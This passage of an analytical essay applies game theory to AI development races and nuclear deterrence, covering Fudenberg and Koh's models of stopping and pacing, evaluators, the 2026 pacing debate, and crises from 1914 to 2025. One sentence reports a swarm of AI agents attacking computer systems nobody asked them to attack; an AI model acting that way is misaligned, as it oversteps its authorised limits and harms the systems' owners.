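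Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given pace, so the effect of extra labs does not come from having more systems that might fail. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

In this model, a single lab can reduce the danger by slowing down, because every lab's system adds to it. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common plan, the other two cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common plan achieves. Labs would also slow to the common pace if each immediately published all its capability findings, since no lab could then get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is usually more dangerous when competitors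 know how capable their rivals are. Sharing the findings themselves has a different effect because it removes the reason to race.

Rules on safety alone reduce the risk much less than a common plan would. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, three racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. With the same share used for safety, a common plan would lower it to 4%.

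## Whether rivals in a race can stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both meant what they said, their companies are in something like a stag hunt. In most of the race models described so far, each side decides once, but real races last for years, and rivals can watch each other and react. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers on whether watching and reacting to each other lets rivals hold back without an enforceable agreement. They model firms, but say the results may also apply to the United States and China.

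### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose only when to stop advancing their technology. Each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm stops, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Pushing the frontier, the more advanced of the two technologies, risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. Both firms know this risk, which never falls as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

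Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. Continuing would raise all its future profits by some proportion, but a disaster would wipe them out. Another month of work is worthwhile if it raises profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, but not if the risk is 4%. The firm should therefore stop when the proportional gain from continuing falls to the risk of disaster. Its discount rate makes no difference, because the gain and the loss both apply to its whole future. In chicken with death, by contrast, patience made the players far more careful.

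The ceiling is the first point at which neither of two level firms benefits from going on, even if its rival stands still. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium goes past the ceiling. The proof works backward, starting with a firm at the ceiling whose rival has already stopped. That firm stops too, because it no longer benefits from going on. If both firms are still running, either can stop knowing that the other will see this and stop immediately, which leaves them level and safe. A firm that goes on instead does worse than by stopping, even in the best case, where its rival stands still. So both stop. With more than two firms, each one that stops knows that all those still running will reason the same way and stop too.

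The ceiling can still be very dangerous. Suppose a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's development lowers them at 25% a year, and the hazard starts at 10% a year and doubles every two years. Both firms then stop at the ceiling, when the hazard reaches 50%. This happens after about 4.6 years, and the chance of a disaster by then is 68%. If the firms could make a binding agreement to stop together on a date of their choice, they would stop when the hazard reached 25%, the rate at which profits grow when both advance. That would be after 2.6 years, with a 35% chance of disaster. Without a binding agreement they cannot stop at that point, because if one firm stopped early, the other would continue alone to the ceiling.

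With other profit functions, the firms may stop short of the ceiling, but never before the point where a firm with no active rival would stop. Either both stop together at the ceiling, or one stops earlier and the other continues for a while without reaching it. The ceiling rises when profits depend more on being ahead and falls when the technology is more dangerous.

A milder hazard can therefore be worse in the long run. If the hazard in the example were constant at 45% a year, neither firm would ever stop and disaster would be certain, whereas at 55% both would stop at once.

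This result holds only if the danger ends when development does. If advanced systems stay dangerous after everyone has stopped improving them, a firm faces the existing risk whether or not it continues, so only the added risk gives it a reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that a severe but steady background risk cannot stop a race of this kind and can even prolong it, because a firm that already expects a disaster has little future to lose.

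### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps improving, so the profits of the firm that stopped first shrink and the hazard continues.

In the main example, the hazard is constant at 100% a year, so disaster comes after one year of racing on average. The discount rate is 10% a year, and development affects profits as in the example above. The ceiling is at the very start because the hazard already exceeds the 50% gain. Measured in years of current profit, a firm's future is worth 10 if both firms stop now and about 1.2 if both race until disaster. A firm that stops alone gets 0.7 if its rival never notices and 4.7 if the rival notices after a year on average.

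Stopping first is thus much better than racing unless the delay is extremely long. The break-even point is an average delay of

(hazard − own gain + loss from rival) / (discount rate × own gain)

which is 0.75/0.05, or 15 years. With longer delays, racing until disaster can sustain itself, because the news of a stop would come too late to help the firm that stopped. Both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium too, so a long delay makes ruin possible without making it certain.

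Slow detection alone does not look like a serious obstacle here, because anyone would notice within 15 years that a rival's models had stopped improving. It is a more serious problem for impatient firms, since the reward for stopping comes later. At a discount rate of 100%, the limit on detection time is a year and a half.

When detection is faster than the limit, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium of this example. But each firm would rather stop second, so the firms may fight a war of attrition beyond the ceiling. The firm that stops second gains only the small lead it builds up before it notices that its rival has stopped, while both lose a great deal by racing on. Fudenberg and Koh use this to bound how far past the ceiling the firms go on average. With the numbers above, the bound is about 15 days if detection takes a day on average and about five months if it takes a week.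 These are worst cases, and the formula gives no bound when the average delay is more than about 20 days.

### Three levels of trust

Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop does more damage. If each firm may be what Fudenberg and Koh call a crazy type, which never stops, a rational firm has to consider that stopping may have no effect on its rival. A government or company that was sure there was no danger would behave like a crazy type.

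Rational firms can coordinate by stopping together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it notices. The table gives a firm's expected payoff, in years of current profit, when it thinks there is a 1 in 12 chance that its rival is rational. The other numbers are the same as in the previous example.

| Average time to notice a stop | Stop together | Wait to see whether the rival has stopped | Stop first | Never stop |
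|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When each firm takes three years to notice what its rival has done, the firms can agree to stop together, because waiting to check on the rival would expose them to the hazard for too long. But neither would stop first, so racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.

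When checking whether the other firm has stopped takes one year, each firm loses less by checking and prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. Stopping first is still not worthwhile. Better monitoring therefore removes the firms' only way to coordinate, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.

When the average delay is six months, a rational rival responds soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile, and the firms can coordinate again, with one stopping and the other following. With these numbers, only average delays between about seven months and 2.3 years rule out stopping altogether.

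For a given speed of detection, Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. With low trust, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With medium trust, stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the probability of this has an upper limit that falls with the square of the odds that a firm is rational. Near the boundary the limit is weak, and in the last row of the table it is 89%.

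A firm that sees only a 1 in 12 chance that its rival is rational has very little trust in it. If that belief were accurate for both firms, both would be rational in only 1 case in 144. In all the others, at least one firm would race until disaster, so coordination would hardly matter. The zones matter most when rational firms trust each other less than they should.

Firms need more trust in each other when the numbers are less extreme. If the hazard is 60% a year instead of 100%, the discount rate is 30% and noticing takes a year, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium unless each thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to be rational. Two rational firms that each thought the other was 50% likely to be rational would destroy themselves.

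### Slowing down and speeding up

Companies seldom give up a technology for good, but they can slow down and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose its speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing what alignment research and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed fraction of the maximum speed. Disaster is possible only while the frontier is above this threshold. If firms pause when the frontier is already above it, their existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

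Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. Pacing means, roughly, that the firm behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits for both its rival and the safety threshold to reach it. Once both firms are at the safety threshold, they advance with it and run no risk. The leader may race a little before it waits, and if the frontier is too far above the safety threshold, the firms race even under the pacing strategy.

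The result depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. In general, the actual hazard rises as the frontier gets further ahead of safety. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the safety threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is constant, the two are equal.

In one of their examples, with time rescaled to years and the hazard held constant, working at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. The discount rate is 30% a year, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both firms keep to the speed of safety, their profits grow by 5% a year, so each firm's future is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profit. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year, but each firm effectively discounts the future by the hazard as well. With a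 hazard of 9% a year, each firm's future is then worth 1/(0.30 + 0.09 − 0.10), or 3.45 years of current profit.

| Hazard per year above the safety threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 4.17 | Racing only |
| 6% | 4 | 3.85 | Racing and pacing |
| 9% | 4 | 3.45 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 4 | 3.13 | Pacing only |

The boundaries are at hazards of 5% and 10%. When both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety, each gives up 5 percentage points of profit growth a year and avoids the hazard, so slowing together is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 5%. A leader that slows down alone gives up 10 points, because its rival keeps going, so it will do so only if the hazard is at least 10%. Between 5% and 10%, each firm wants to slow down if the other does. In general, the boundaries are (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a,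 where g is safety's share of the maximum speed, a is the gain from a firm's own progress and b is the loss from its rival's.

As in the first paper, the mildest hazard leads to the worst long-run result. At 4% a year, the firms race, and disaster comes after 25 years on average. At 12%, they can keep pace with safety and avoid disaster. At 9%, the same payoffs can lead to either permanent safety or certain disaster.

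Suppose the hazard is 9%, and a leader at the safety threshold is one year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up in two years. The leader's future is worth 3.70 if the rival slows down too, and 3.40 if the rival keeps racing and the leader goes back to racing. Racing from the start is worth 3.45. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will do the same. The required chance is fairly low, but it rises as the hazard gets closer to 5%.

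Firms that delay pacing too long may no longer find it worthwhile. With the same numbers, two evenly matched firms will wait for safety to catch up only if their systems are less than about seven and a half months of full-speed work ahead. If the gap is larger, the wait would take more than 15 months, and the risk and lost growth during that time would outweigh the later benefits. The firms would keep racing, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

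### What history can add

The strategies in the table depend only on how advanced the firms and safety are at each moment. If firms can also react to past conduct, they can sustain pacing with the grim strategy from the prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms race forever once either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, this works if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The threat is credible because racing is an equilibrium.

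Letting firms react to the past can also increase the danger. If a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough, the two firms can do better by taking turns running ahead of safety than by pacing. The best equilibrium for the firms is then not the safest one, so a regulator could not assume that firms able to cooperate would do so to remove the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date in any equilibrium. A firm can always secure the value of racing. It can often secure more by pausing, because its rival then controls the frontier alone and has its own reasons to avoid a disaster that would ruin both. Each firm can count on this at later stages too, which raises what it can secure at earlier ones. A path cannot be an equilibrium if it is so dangerous that the firms' combined payoff is less than the total they can secure. The limit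 applies when the firms start level at the safety threshold, safety advances at more than half the maximum speed, and the discount rate is higher than the gain from a firm's own progress. It is never higher than the risk from racing at full speed, but it covers only finite periods and does not show that disaster can be avoided forever.

### Faster safety research

Faster progress on safety favours pacing because states give up less by slowing down. If safety advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed instead of half, the boundaries in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%. A hazard of 9% would then rule out always racing.

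If the hazard is constant, fast enough safety research ends the race entirely, because both boundaries fall to zero as safety approaches the maximum speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that this is not true when the hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above safety. Faster safety research then also makes racing less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away more slowly, and this nearly cancels the effect that would otherwise end the race.

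In the example, suppose the hazard rises by a fixed number of percentage points for each year of full-speed work by which the frontier leads safety research. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed, racing is an equilibrium when that number is below about 7.5. This threshold falls toward 4 as safety research approaches the maximum speed. Below 4, the firms can end up racing however fast safety research advances, as long as it remains slower than they are.

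### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. The rival first sees the capability at deployment, so a firm that has promised to pace can secretly work at full speed during the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot erase.

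With a constant hazard, the longest lag at which pacing survives in the example is as follows.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails with any lag |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing survives any lag |

Secrecy is thus a serious problem only when pacing is barely worthwhile. A lag of a few months between training and release would matter little at 9% but could be decisive at 5.5%. Racing is also an equilibrium whatever the lag or the level of hazard, though Fudenberg and Koh show this for a weaker kind of equilibrium that does not require threats to be credible.

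They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag, and they name METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the first paper, faster detection could at first do harm, but only when firms doubted each other's rationality and wanted to check before committing. In the second paper, firms have no such doubts, so more transparency can only help.

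### The debate over pacing in 2026

These questions became political in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier.

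*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

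According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk supported the idea. President Trump rejected it as a gift to China.

If the company leaders are sincere, they are in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each would slow down if the others did but not alone. But a firm that meant to race would also want its rivals to slow down, because their progress lowers its profits. Public support for pacing is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do. Letting evaluators in is better evidence, because they make it easier to detect whether the company later stops pacing.

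Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that it would work. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because governments require it and threaten heavy fines. Without that backing, evaluators would either take high salaries from the industry they are supposed to watch or earn much less than the people around them and soon apply for jobs there. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with the energy company Enron, whose fraud it failed to report as auditor.

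This is a problem for the models as well as the plan. In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped may be late but is never false. If a company can influence its evaluators, its rivals have less reason to believe news that it has stopped, and inspections would shorten the lag less than Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

Other critics think pacing would mainly protect the companies already in front. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race and preparing to go public. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the concern that a slowdown would consolidate the leading companies' power just as others are trying to catch up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

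Pacing could make everyone safer even if, as critics suspect, companies would profit from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace only because it is more profitable for them, which is why no government has to force them. Under their pacing strategy, firms that are behind go at full speed until they reach the frontier, so the leader gives up its lead. A limit on the frontier alone would work in this way, but a limit on everyone's rate of progress would keep the leaders ahead and give the critics a much stronger case.

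The antitrust question is harder to avoid. In the middle region, firms that expect each other to race will race, even though they would all prefer to pace. To change those expectations, they probably have to discuss how fast to develop their products, which competition law normally discourages. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Grim punishment needs no written contract, but the firms still have to agree on what counts as a departure.

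### Two equal players and a known hazard

Both papers assume two firms with the same profit function. The backward argument in the first paper extends to more firms, but Fudenberg and Koh prove the results on trust and pacing only for two. With many firms, one that prefers to race could push the frontier beyond the safe level, leaving the others with little to gain by holding back.

The firms also agree on the size of the hazard. In the example with pacing, the agreement fails if even one firm thinks the hazard is below 5%, because that firm expects to do better by racing even if everyone else races in response. Experts disagree about the danger of advanced AI by far more than the gap between 4% and 9%. Small differences of opinion could matter too, since private doubts can rule out the peaceful equilibrium of a stag hunt. The two papers do not include such doubts.

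The second paper also simplifies safety progress by assuming that it advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If safety research depends on studying advanced models, a long pause would slow safety progress too. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

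Applying the results to states is also difficult because they depend on how much each side loses when the other gets ahead. Intense rivalry can make pacing more worthwhile, because racing together gains each side less when each loses more from the other's progress. In the example, if that loss rises from 10% to 15% and nothing else changes, the hazard needed to make pacing worthwhile falls from 5% to 2.5%. But a state that fears its rival may also value its own lead more, which raises the hazard thresholds again. A government that sees no danger in the technology would behave like the crazy type in the first paper, and neither faster detection nor the threat of a race would make it stop.

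## Which game states are playing

The views described so far differ partly because they start from different games. The choice matters for policy because an act that prevents war in chicken can cause it in a stag hunt. Suppose a government puts its forces on alert and announces that it will never back down, and its rival's estimate of the chance of aggression rises from 40% to 70%. With the chicken payoffs used so far, a player should yield once that chance is above 50%, so the announcement makes the rival yield. In the strike game, a government should strike once the chance is above two thirds, so the same announcement leads the rival to attack.

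A reassuring gesture that lowers the rival's estimate from 70% to 40% prevents an attack in the strike game, but in chicken it encourages the rival to stand firm.

### Deterrence and spirals

Jervis called these two dangers the deterrence model and the spiral model in a 1976 book. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, war in the deterrence model starts with concessions. A government gives way to satisfy its rival, which concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government decides to resist, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far. In the spiral model, war starts with punishment. A government punishes its rival to make it behave better, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The government then decides that it was too lenient and punishes harder.

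Governments in a spiral have trouble noticing it, because they tend to assume that everyone knows they mean no harm. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. On that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved that the Soviet Union was aggressive. Jervis thinks Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

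According to the teaching note, threats are safest against a state that has large hidden aims and knows it, because such a state will see any concession as weakness. Concessions are safer when the rival sincerely believes its claims are just, even if they are not. They are more dangerous when the rival is strong, or when the concession would help it take more later.

These models are broader than the two games. Anger can drive a spiral as well as fear, and the deterrence model is about what a rival learns from one crisis to the next. But they lead to the same practical problem. A government has to know what its rival fears or hopes for before it can tell whether firmness will help.

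### What turns one game into another

Jervis points out that a stag hunt becomes chicken if war is so damaging that both sides would rather be exploited than fight. This makes sense if being exploited means losing a province, but a government may still prefer to fight if the alternative is suffering a nuclear attack.

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) work out the conditions more exactly. Suppose two equal states each hold half of a territory. Holding all of it is worth 1 and holding half is worth 0.71, so losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Each state can challenge the other by claiming more. If only one does, it claims as much as the other would give up without a fight. If both do, they fight, and each has an even chance of taking everything and bears the cost of fighting. The table gives two examples I calculated from their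 model. The gains exclude the cost of challenging, such as sanctions.

| Cost of fighting | Chance that a lone challenger wins if the other side resists | Gain from challenging a rival that also challenges | Gain from challenging a rival that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.29 |

If a challenge costs 0.32, a state in the first row should challenge only if it expects its rival to, as in a stag hunt. If a challenge costs 0.2, a state in the second row should challenge only if it expects its rival not to, as in chicken. With this value for land, the game can be a stag hunt only if fighting costs less than about 0.21 and moving first gives a large advantage.

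In this model, the game is always chicken if a state cares more about gaining its rival's land than about keeping its own. This might happen when the territory is a matter of national prestige and cannot sensibly be divided.

Two states may play chicken over a border and a stag hunt over their missiles at the same time. Chicken seems to fit nuclear rivals because nuclear war is about as destructive as fighting can get, and Baliga and Sjöström say their result fits the idea of the Cold War as a series of chicken races. But they assume that a state facing a challenge can always concede. The victim of a surprise attack cannot, and Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that fear of such an attack could produce a stag hunt even when war is very destructive.

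Even how much a state should spend on defence depends on which game it is playing. In chicken, a state can gain by spending more on missile defence than the protection alone would justify, because it then looks less afraid of a fight and its rival backs off. In a stag hunt, it may do better to spend less than the protection would justify, to avoid frightening its rival into attacking.

### Secure second strikes and small wars

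If second strikes were perfectly secure, the strike game would not be dangerous, because even a government that expected an attack would gain nothing by striking first. Refraining would never be worse than striking, and it would be better if there were any chance that the rival would also refrain.

Real forces fall short of this, and recent changes could make them more or less secure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned in June 2026 that nuclear states are taking warheads out of storage and putting them on delivery systems, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*. The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026) reports that SIPRI thinks India may have deployed 12 warheads, its first. Putting warheads on hidden submarines makes a second strike more secure, while putting them on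 missiles at known bases makes them quicker to use but gives a rival more reason to hit those bases first.

States would still have disputes even if each could always retaliate after a first strike. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. Jervis agrees that this can make cooperation easier, but notes that the rival may take advantage of its new safety to commit hostile acts. This is the stability-instability paradox again, in which each side may feel freer to start a smaller fight once neither fears a surprise attack.

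To see how this affects the risk of nuclear war, suppose the payoffs are the usual ones for chicken, except that if both sides stand firm, they fight a limited war. Each side gets 1.5 if the war stays limited, which is better than the 1 from yielding, and −100 if it turns nuclear.

| Risk that a limited war turns nuclear | Chance that each side stands firm | Chance of a limited war | Chance of nuclear war per dispute |
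|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 99% | 0.49% |
| 2% | 40% | 16% | 0.31% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

When the risk of escalation is below about 0.5%, each side does better by standing firm, whatever the other does. The dispute is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the two sides always fight. Above 0.5%, the dispute is a game of chicken again, and the table shows the mixed equilibrium. Nuclear war is most likely at the boundary between the two games. Cutting the risk of escalation from 10% to 2% makes nuclear war more than three times as likely, because the two sides fight much more often. Cutting it from 0.5% to 0.1% makes nuclear war about a fifth as likely.

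These numbers are invented, and they apply only if both sides know the risk. If both sides fight because they think the risk is 0.1% when it is really 2%, the chance of nuclear war per dispute is 2%, more than six times what it would be if they knew the truth. I think this is the most worrying version of the paradox, because a government that has fought several limited wars without disaster could easily underestimate the risk in this way.

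In Baliga and Sjöström's model, conflict similarly becomes more likely and then less likely as fighting becomes more damaging. It becomes more likely at first because a challenger can demand more from a rival that is desperate to avoid a fight. Once the rival would give up everything, further damage only makes challengers more cautious. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, seems to share the worry about smaller wars. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he called a regional nuclear conflict a greater danger than a surprise mass strike.

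### July 1914

The First World War is the standard example of a spiral, but parts of the July crisis look like a game of chicken. Austria-Hungary, with German support, threatened Serbia, and Russia backed Serbia. Each side had reason to hope that the other would give way. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, emphasise that Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, did not believe Britain would fight for Belgium. They suggest that Germany might have been more careful if he had.

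The end of July 1914 offers a rough test, because Germany faced two shows of firmness within about two days. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned the German ambassador that Britain might not stay out of a war involving France. That night Bethmann Hollweg urged Austria-Hungary to accept mediation. On 30 July Russia ordered general mobilisation. Germany replied with an ultimatum, began its own mobilisation and declared war on 1 August.

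The British warning briefly had the effect one would expect in chicken, while Russian mobilisation had the effect one would expect in a stag hunt. German plans required a quick victory over France before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian preparation made waiting more dangerous. Jervis thinks that even a Germany content with the status quo would almost have had to adopt such a plan, because it could not hold off both enemies at once.

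So Germany may have been playing chicken with Britain and a stag hunt with Russia. If so, an earlier British commitment might have prevented the war, while an earlier Russian mobilisation would probably have started it sooner. Some historians reject both readings and argue that German leaders wanted a war in 1914, before Russia became too strong. They suspect Bethmann Hollweg appealed to Vienna partly to put the blame on Russia. The best evidence would be what he and the generals said privately about Russia before it mobilised. Relief at the prospect of a Russian retreat would suggest they were playing chicken, while disappointment would suggest they wanted the war.

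### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise in which staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a possible Western surprise attack since 1981.

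During the exercise, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. In chicken, a rival's show of readiness should make a state more cautious, so the Soviet alert looks more like a move in a stag hunt, in which each side's preparations alarm the other. The United States did not respond with an alert of its own. Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, learned of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces. A matching alert might have convinced Soviet commanders that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

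How close this came to war depends on what Soviet leaders believed. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles later argued that the war scare is largely a myth and that the Soviet leadership did not expect an attack. The alert is consistent with both views, since a government may ready its aircraft because it fears losing them, plans to use them, or is taking a routine precaution during a rival's exercise. Minutes showing that Soviet leaders discussed striking first would be strong evidence for a stag hunt. If they never discussed the exercise, Miles is probably right.

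### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes a mixture of firmness and restraint. India hit cities in the Pakistani heartland that many had thought too sensitive to attack, but it avoided military targets and called the strikes "non-escalatory". Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft.

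The restraint did not last. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* reports that Pakistan sent drones against Indian bases that night and India attacked Pakistani radar the next day. India later struck air and missile bases that, in SIPRI's assessment, probably had nuclear roles, according to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May with American help.

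For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military officers from both countries. She uses a classification by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia McDonald, which depends on how strong the reasons are for using nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot control escalation |
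|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons for first use | Staircase: leaders climb toward nuclear use by deliberate steps | Firestorm: both dangers are present at once |
| Weak reasons for first use | Stability-instability: limited fighting, little nuclear danger | Brinkmanship: war could come through accident or miscalculation |

McClafferty concludes that both sides saw themselves in the bottom left cell. They thought there was little reason to use nuclear weapons first and that they could keep the fighting limited, so they took greater risks with conventional forces. The low level of nuclear signalling fits this conclusion. A stag hunt does not fit well, since neither government seems to have feared a nuclear first strike.

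The fighting looks more like chicken, with each side trying not to be the one to give way. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), General Anil Chauhan, India's former Chief of Defence Staff, said that India was determined to deliver the final strike. It had cleared further strikes on Sargodha, the site of a major air base, even after Pakistan asked for talks. Two governments cannot both strike last, but confusion about the results may have helped because it let both declare victory and stop.

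Kilgour and Zagare's model offers another explanation of how the fighting began. A challenger decides whether to start a conflict, and the defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate. If each side knows the other's preferences, they never fight a limited war, because either the challenger holds back or the defender concedes. Limited wars happen mainly when a challenger wrongly expects the defender to concede. The Stimson Center does find that each side sometimes surprised the other. But in the model a surprised challenger doesn't escalate, for fear that the defender will match it, whereas India went on to hit more important targets.

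It is unclear whether the two governments were right to think they were in control. Chauhan also said that an Indian drone searching for radar near Sargodha may have mistakenly hit the Kirana Hills, a site linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. If Pakistani leaders had taken this for the start of an attack on their nuclear weapons, the crisis could have changed from chicken to a stag hunt within minutes. The most useful evidence would therefore be what they thought when the bases and the hills were hit, and whether anyone proposed moving or arming nuclear weapons. Interviews with former officials and experts are weaker evidence, because people more easily believe a crisis was under control once it has ended well.

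### Iran in 2026

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme continued through 2026. *全球核风险多点升温* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 环球杂志, reports that the United States and Israel have twice attacked Iran during negotiations, and that President Trump has threatened to bomb another underground site if there is no agreement. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the two sides cannot destroy each other, but the same question arises of whether the deterrence model or the spiral model applies. A credible threat may stop Iranian leaders from building a bomb if they think it is optional. If they think that only a bomb can protect them, each attack strengthens the case for one, and attacks during talks make talking look pointless. Records of how Iran's leaders discussed the bomb before and after each attack would help show which model fits.

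### What would settle the matter

Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, lists reasons a leader might use nuclear weapons first, and some of them closely match a particular game. A leader who strikes because an attack seems imminent, or because the weapons will be lost if not used, is in a stag hunt. A leader who expects nuclear use to force a concession is playing something like chicken. A preventive motive fits neither game well. A government that wants to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later may attack even if it expects no attack now, and the rival's promises about its present intentions would not reassure it.

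The best evidence would be private estimates that leaders made before they acted. Public statements are less reliable, because almost every government that starts a war says it feared an attack. It would also help to know what leaders did when their expectations changed. A government that becomes more cautious when it learns that its rival will not back down is behaving as in chicken, and one that speeds up its preparations is behaving as in a stag hunt.

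Historians need these records from both sides, because two governments can misjudge which game the other thinks it is playing. One may think it is playing chicken and make a show of firmness, while its frightened rival thinks it is in a stag hunt and prepares to strike. Historians can learn from American records that NATO meant Able Archer as an exercise, but they need Soviet records to learn how Moscow interpreted it.

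## What eighty years without nuclear war show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Researchers draw different conclusions from this record about how high the risk of nuclear war is and whether it is falling.

### What survival alone can tell

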